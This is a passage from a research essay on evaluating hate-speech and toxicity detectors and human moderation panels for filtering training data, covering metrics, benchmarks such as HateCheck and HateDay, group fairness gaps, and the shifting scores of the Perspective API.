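In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply precedent on a much larger scale at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. One model writes a short summary of each new post, quoting its most suspicious phrases word for word. Software then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided cases. Each case that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label, and if none is, the post goes to a person. To change the policy, staff relabel cases in the library without retraining any model. For example, if a panel decided that a reclaimed word was acceptable, staff could relabel the affected cases, and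 similar posts would then get the new verdict.

The researchers tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, including 10,000 whose correct label changed with the policy. In the best categories, about 87% of the labels it applied were correct, and it found about 90% of the posts that should have been labelled. Developers could build a similar library of web pages, but friendly and hostile uses of a slur would retrieve the same precedents if their wording were identical.

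The public may trust panels of experts more than juries of ordinary users. Survey participants in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) strongly preferred the expert panels. Of the participants, 30% worried that jurors would impose their own views and 26% that nobody would vet jurors properly. But an expert in moderation may not know how drag queens talk to each other, so a trusted panel still needs members or advisers who do.

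### What the work costs reviewers

Reviewers of removed text see a high concentration of the worst material. In the C4 audit, 31% of the deleted pages fell into largely sexual groups, so someone who read 2,400 deleted pages would read about 740 from those groups, as well as others containing racist abuse.

*HateBuffer* (2025) describes a tool meant to make such work less distressing. It hides the name of the targeted group and rewrites offensive phrases in milder words. The researchers compared it with ordinary moderation of Korean hate speech, and let one set of participants reveal the original text when they wanted to. Reviewers of reclaimed slurs would need that option often, because their judgement may depend on the target and the exact word.

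Careful judgement also costs more than quick ratings. In the experiment on discussion, Chen and Zhang paid 50 cents for each toxicity rating, and the median worker earned $15.90 an hour. Workers who joined discussions received $20 for an hour. With four people for every ten comments, discussion cost $8 per comment before bonuses. Discussing 1% of C4's pages at that price would cost about $29 million, and web pages take longer to read than comments.

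If a developer wants text about a group to be reviewed by members of that group, the work falls most heavily on minorities. Suppose that 20 of a developer's 1,000 reviewers are transgender, and the developer wants three transgender people to read each of 5,000 contested pages about transgender people. Each of the 20 would have to read 750 pages, many of which would attack transgender people. If all 1,000 reviewers shared the work equally, each would read 15.

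Authors from minorities do unpaid work as well. The person who published the Arabic post had to appeal to Meta twice and then to the Oversight Board, and told the Board that homophobic trolls report the account's posts in large numbers. People who write web pages can't appeal when a filter removes their page from a training corpus, because nobody tells them.

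## Measuring whether a detector or a panel is right

To measure how often a detector is wrong, a researcher needs right answers to compare it with. If six of ten people find the backhanded compliment acceptable and four find it offensive, the researcher can take the majority's verdict as right, have trained annotators apply a written rule, or count how many of the ten agree with the detector. A detector that passes the remark is fully right by the majority's verdict, but only six of the ten people agree with it. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that researchers who want to fix datasets until the disagreement is gone oversimplify the problem and hide the source of the disagreement, which may be the annotator, the text or the context.

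### Accuracy, precision, recall and agreement

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 comments and a detector then judges the same ones.

| | Reviewers: offensive | Reviewers: not offensive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Detector passes | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the reviewers' labels, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 30 out of 60, or 50%. Recall is the share of offensive comments that the detector catches, 30 out of 50, or 60%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.55.

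A program that never flags anything would also be 95% accurate, because 950 of the comments are harmless, but its recall would be zero. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when offensive text is rare, as it is in most web collections.

The agreement score, which measures improvement over chance, corrects for this. If the detector flagged 6% of comments at random, it would still match the reviewers 89.6% of the time. Its score is therefore (0.95 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896), or 0.52. The program that never flags anything scores zero.

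Low precision mostly hurts people who write harmless text, and low recall hurts people who have to read abuse, so a developer should report both. But all these scores measure agreement with the reviewers' labels, which may be wrong. If the reviewers wrongly called the picnic sentence offensive, a detector that flagged it would get a higher score for making the same mistake.

### What happens when every annotator counts

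*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) measured how much classifiers' scores depend on majority labels, using 1.8 million comments from a Jigsaw competition, each rated by four to ten people. The competition scored classifiers by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

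The best published classifier had an AUC of 0.95 when compared with majority labels. Gordon and colleagues also considered a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's verdict. It would score a perfect 1 against majority labels, but it scored only 0.73 against the annotators' individual views. The 0.95 and 0.73 belong to different classifiers, although the paper's summary presents the second figure as a correction of the first. A real model that the researchers trained fell from 0.97 to 0.73 when compared with individual views instead of majority labels.

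Some disagreement comes from people answering inconsistently, so the researchers tried to remove that part first. They used about 100,000 cases in which someone had rated the same comment more than once. If a person gives an answer other than their usual one with probability *p*, two ratings will differ with probability

*r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

On one group of comments that closely divided annotators, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *p* about 17.6%. The paper's formula then changes a 60–40 split on such a comment to roughly 65–35. The researchers treated the remaining disagreement as real differences of opinion.

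After this adjustment, the imaginary classifier had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.49. More than half of the "toxic" judgements therefore came from people whom the majority had outvoted. On a task with clearer answers, identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, accuracy was still 99.7% after the same adjustment.

A classifier that predicted the share of objectors could exceed the AUC of 0.73 that the paper treats as an upper limit, yet lead to the same deletions. The paper's imaginary classifier answers only yes or no, whereas AUC rewards graded scores that put a comment with nine objectors above one with six. Precision and recall depend on the deletions themselves, so they are better evidence here. The correction for inconsistency is also only partial. In a test on comments that someone had rated at least three times, it brought the measured accuracy 27% closer to the figure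 based on each person's most frequent answer.

### Scoring predictions against a split vote

A detector that predicts the share of people who object needs a different kind of score. The backhanded compliment's soft label was 0.4 for "offensive", which leaves 0.6 for "not offensive". If a detector predicts 0.3 and 0.7, the Manhattan distance between the two is

|0.3 − 0.4| + |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.2

Suppose a detector gives a remark a 0.05 probability of being offensive and a 0.95 probability of being inoffensive, and this prediction is at a distance of 0.7 from the panel's split. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would pass the remark and match the majority label, but its prediction would give almost no sign that anyone on the panel objected.

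*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a competition in predicting disagreement, explains that the organisers adopted this distance because cross-entropy, their previous measure, has counterintuitive properties. Developers use cross-entropy as the loss when training on soft labels. A perfect prediction of 0.4 for the compliment has a cross-entropy of 0.67. A mistaken prediction of 0.2 for a comment that nobody found offensive has a cross-entropy of only 0.22, so the mistake appears better than the perfect prediction.

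Another way to check such a detector is calibration. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of unstated arguments in political tweets, tests whether tweets with a score of 0.6 received about three votes out of five. Calibration isn't enough by itself. If 5% of all votes in a collection are for "offensive", a detector that gives every text a score of 0.05 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish offensive texts from the rest.

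All these measures average over annotators, so a detector can score well while failing a few people badly. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) also scores the model against each annotator separately and reports the average for the 10% with the lowest scores. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how it treats the worst off. However, some of those annotators may have labelled carelessly.

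### Tests made of matching sentences

An average score doesn't show which kinds of sentence a detector gets wrong, so Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 29 kinds of short test sentence for *HateCheck*. They first reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people from organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen kinds are hateful. The other 11 are harmless but resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants". Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers kept the 3,728 on which at least four agreed with the intended label.

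Two commercial detectors, Perspective and SiftNinja, were tested around the end of 2020. For Perspective, the test used its score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Sentences | Perspective correct | SiftNinja correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | 100% | 4.5% |
| Hateful statements with a "no" or "not" that reverses them | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Quoting hate to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |
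| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| All hateful sentences | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless sentences | 48.2% | 86.6% |

Perspective flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die", apparently because such sentences resemble threats. SiftNinja passed most harmless sentences because it passed almost everything except reclaimed slurs, which both detectors usually flagged. A developer would choose Perspective after looking only at the threats, but SiftNinja after looking only at the harmless sentences.

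Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a HateCheck test shows only the absence of a particular weakness. They left out humour because their interviewees and earlier researchers disagreed about when a joke is hateful. They also left out anything that needs context, and the average test sentence has only nine words. The backhanded compliment would not qualify, since people disagree about it. The leading models of 2026 get nearly all of HateCheck right, so it no longer separates them well.

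### Tests on ordinary posts

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests how detectors perform on what people actually write. It uses 240,000 random tweets from 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet using detailed guidelines. On average, only 0.7% were hateful.

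The researchers measured average precision, which is high only if a detector ranks hateful posts above nearly all others. Across the detectors they tested, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on older research datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

These figures exaggerate how much harder real tweets are. A detector that ranked posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts, which is about 69% in the English HateCheck and 0.7% in the random tweets. The detectors therefore scored about 13 times the chance level on the tweets, and their HateCheck score is less impressive than it looks. But a platform has to find hate among ordinary posts, so the score on the tweets is a better guide to how a detector will perform there.

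Many of the mistakes involved posts that were rude but not hateful, which made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best detector scored highest in each language or country. Some of the neutral tweets with high scores quoted hateful words, just as the mayor sentence quotes an insult. Tonneau and colleagues also found that detectors did better where research datasets covered the groups that people in that country or language actually attack (a correlation of 0.76). Political hate, for instance, was 66% of all hate in the German tweets, but researchers have studied it much less than its frequency would suggest. The number of labelled examples made no significant difference to how well detectors did.

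With these detectors, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, or 5.1 million a day in English, to catch more than 80% of hateful tweets. Reviewing 1% would usually catch 20% to 40% of them.

The detectors were Perspective, small open classifiers and two language models with 8 billion weights, so the results don't show how a leading 2026 model would do. The newer models tested on random Bluesky posts still wrongly flagged many of them. Random samples can also contain too few rare cases to measure recall precisely. The Kenyan sample of 20,000 tweets included only 31 hateful ones, so if a detector caught half of them, its recall would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. If one tweet in 10,000 contained a reclaimed slur, a sample of that size would have about two. A developer needs tests written for such cases, as well as random samples to find out how common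 each mistake is. A developer filtering training data would also need random web pages, which neither test contains.

### Comparing error rates between groups

A detector can fail a group by flagging harmless text about it or by missing attacks on it, so developers should compare each error rate across groups. Vergani (2026), in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?*, summarises a review of 56 studies of hate speech detection, only 35.7% of which fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

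A detector's false positive rate can differ between groups because of the sentences chosen for the test. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless sentences without reclaimed slurs and 50% of harmless sentences with them, whichever group the sentences concern. If 20 of the 100 harmless test sentences about one group contain reclaimed slurs, and none of those about another group do, the false positive rate will be 11.6% for the first group and 2% for the second.

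Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this problem by using only the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven of its groups, with only the group's name changed. They calculated each group's excess error, its error rate minus the average rate for the other six groups on the same templates. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the other six versions, that template adds a full error to women's excess.

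Four language models from Chinese companies all scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences. On the full test, GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the compared sentences used matching templates, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 harmless sentences about Black people that the model flagged contained reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. Black people who use those words still lose their posts, but a developer would need to correct how the model handles reclaimed slurs rather than how it handles any mention of Black people.

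Hy4 Preview still missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than matching sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech.

Wang and Song then gave the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4 also began to miss more hate against immigrants because the definition doesn't mention immigration status.

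Sentences that differ only in the group they name can still differ in meaning. In "I really am just going to murder that woman", "woman" may be the ordinary way to refer to someone, whereas a speaker who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention the group. A reader could reasonably judge the two threats differently, although HateCheck labels both as hateful. This can't explain every case, since Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general.

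Someone also has to decide which rates should be equal across groups. The imaginary classifier that caught 90% of toxic documents and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones could have those same rates for text about two different groups. But if 10% of the text about the first group is toxic and only 1% of the text about the second, 67% of its flags would be correct for the first group and 15% for the second. Xu and Jurgens note that research on annotator disagreement usually reports gaps between groups without stating what result would be fair.

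### Perspective as a yardstick

For years, many researchers measured toxicity with Perspective without checking it against anything else. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers compared it with other detectors in 83 of them and used it to study online discussion in 50. Others used it to filter training text or grade language models, and 18 were mainly critiques.

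Researchers also used Perspective's scores as labels to train methods for making models less toxic, then measured the results with Perspective again. If the labels were wrong, a model that learned the errors would score better on the final test. Only an outside check, such as the human ratings that Welbl and colleagues collected, could reveal this.

Perspective's scores for the same text also changed over time. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test, was built from 100,000 web sentences, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. In the test, a language model continues the first half of each sentence, called the prompt, and Perspective scores what the model writes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the sentences in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The top quarter of the scale now held about 5,000 of them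 instead of 25,000. The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, but its counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%.

Jigsaw had been retraining Perspective, often without telling users. The lower scores may have been an improvement, since the old version flagged much harmless text. But researchers were comparing new results with old ones as if the scoring hadn't changed. HELM, a public ranking of language models, had scored its 37 models at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' answers together, 13 models' toxicity figures changed and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. The average worst-case score for a recently published method of reducing toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6% on the same text. A researcher who compared a new method with the old figures could mistake a change in Perspective for an improvement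 in the method.

They recommend publishing what each model wrote, with the date it was scored, and rescoring everything before comparing. People who maintain a ranking could also keep a fixed set of texts and rescore them whenever they add a model, to check whether the detector has changed. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to rescore anything with it.

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor to Perspective, several of which follow directly from Perspective's failures. Every result should be tied to a named, fixed version of the detector so that others can repeat it. The developers should state what the detector measures and where that measure stops applying, and report its performance in each language separately. The detector should accept information about the speaker, the target and the conversation, and indicate when that information is missing. Its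 score should reflect how much people agree.

The detector should also be independent of the systems it grades, with open weights, training data and annotation instructions. Affected communities should help define toxicity, and their disagreements should stay in the data. Outside auditors should check the detector, and several institutions should fund it so that it can continue if one withdraws.

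None of the classifiers the researchers examined both has fixed versions and states clearly what it measures. Shared ownership has at least one precedent, since Meta handed Dynabench, its platform for testing models, to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022. One remaining difficulty is that information about speakers and annotators is personal, and leaks would most harm the minorities the detector is meant to treat better. Another is that the researchers don't estimate what a successor would cost.

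### How to test a human panel

A panel can make the same kinds of mistake as a detector, so developers should test it too. They can show it some texts a second time, a few weeks later and mixed with new ones. A panel that gives its usual verdict on each text 90% of the time will contradict itself on 18% of the repeated texts. A second panel, chosen in the same way, should also judge the repeated texts. If the two panels disagree with each other much more often than each disagrees with itself, the verdicts depend on who is on the panel. An agreement score alone can't show this because, as Xu and Jurgens point out, it doesn't distinguish ambiguous texts from unreliable annotators.

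The panel's reasons need a separate test. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, assesses models' explanations for plausibility and for faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reason led to the verdict. A developer could check a panel's faithfulness by changing the detail it cites. If the panel keeps the picnic sentence because the author is gay, it should reconsider when told that the author is an outsider making fun of gay people. The developer could also give the reasons to new readers and see whether they reach the same verdicts on similar texts.

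People affected by the decisions should also have a chance to reject them, including those a text describes, those who write in that style and those who might read what the model produces. Each group's answers should be counted separately. If a targeted group is 5% of those surveyed and only 30% of its members accept the panel's decisions, while 85% of everyone else does, overall acceptance is still 82%. Acceptance doesn't prove that a decision is right, but such low acceptance in one group is a good reason to review it.

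Finally, a developer can filter the same collection in three ways and train a small model on each version. One filter would follow rules based on the panel's decisions, another would use a toxicity classifier, and the third would remove the same amount of text at random. The developer could compare how well the models predict harmless text in the affected dialects, how well they recognise abuse, and how often they write it. Similar experiments by Welbl and colleagues and by Longpre and colleagues used only automated filters, so they don't show whether a panel would do better. The people who rate the models' writing shouldn't be members of the panel, or the test would be as circular as those that relied on Perspective.
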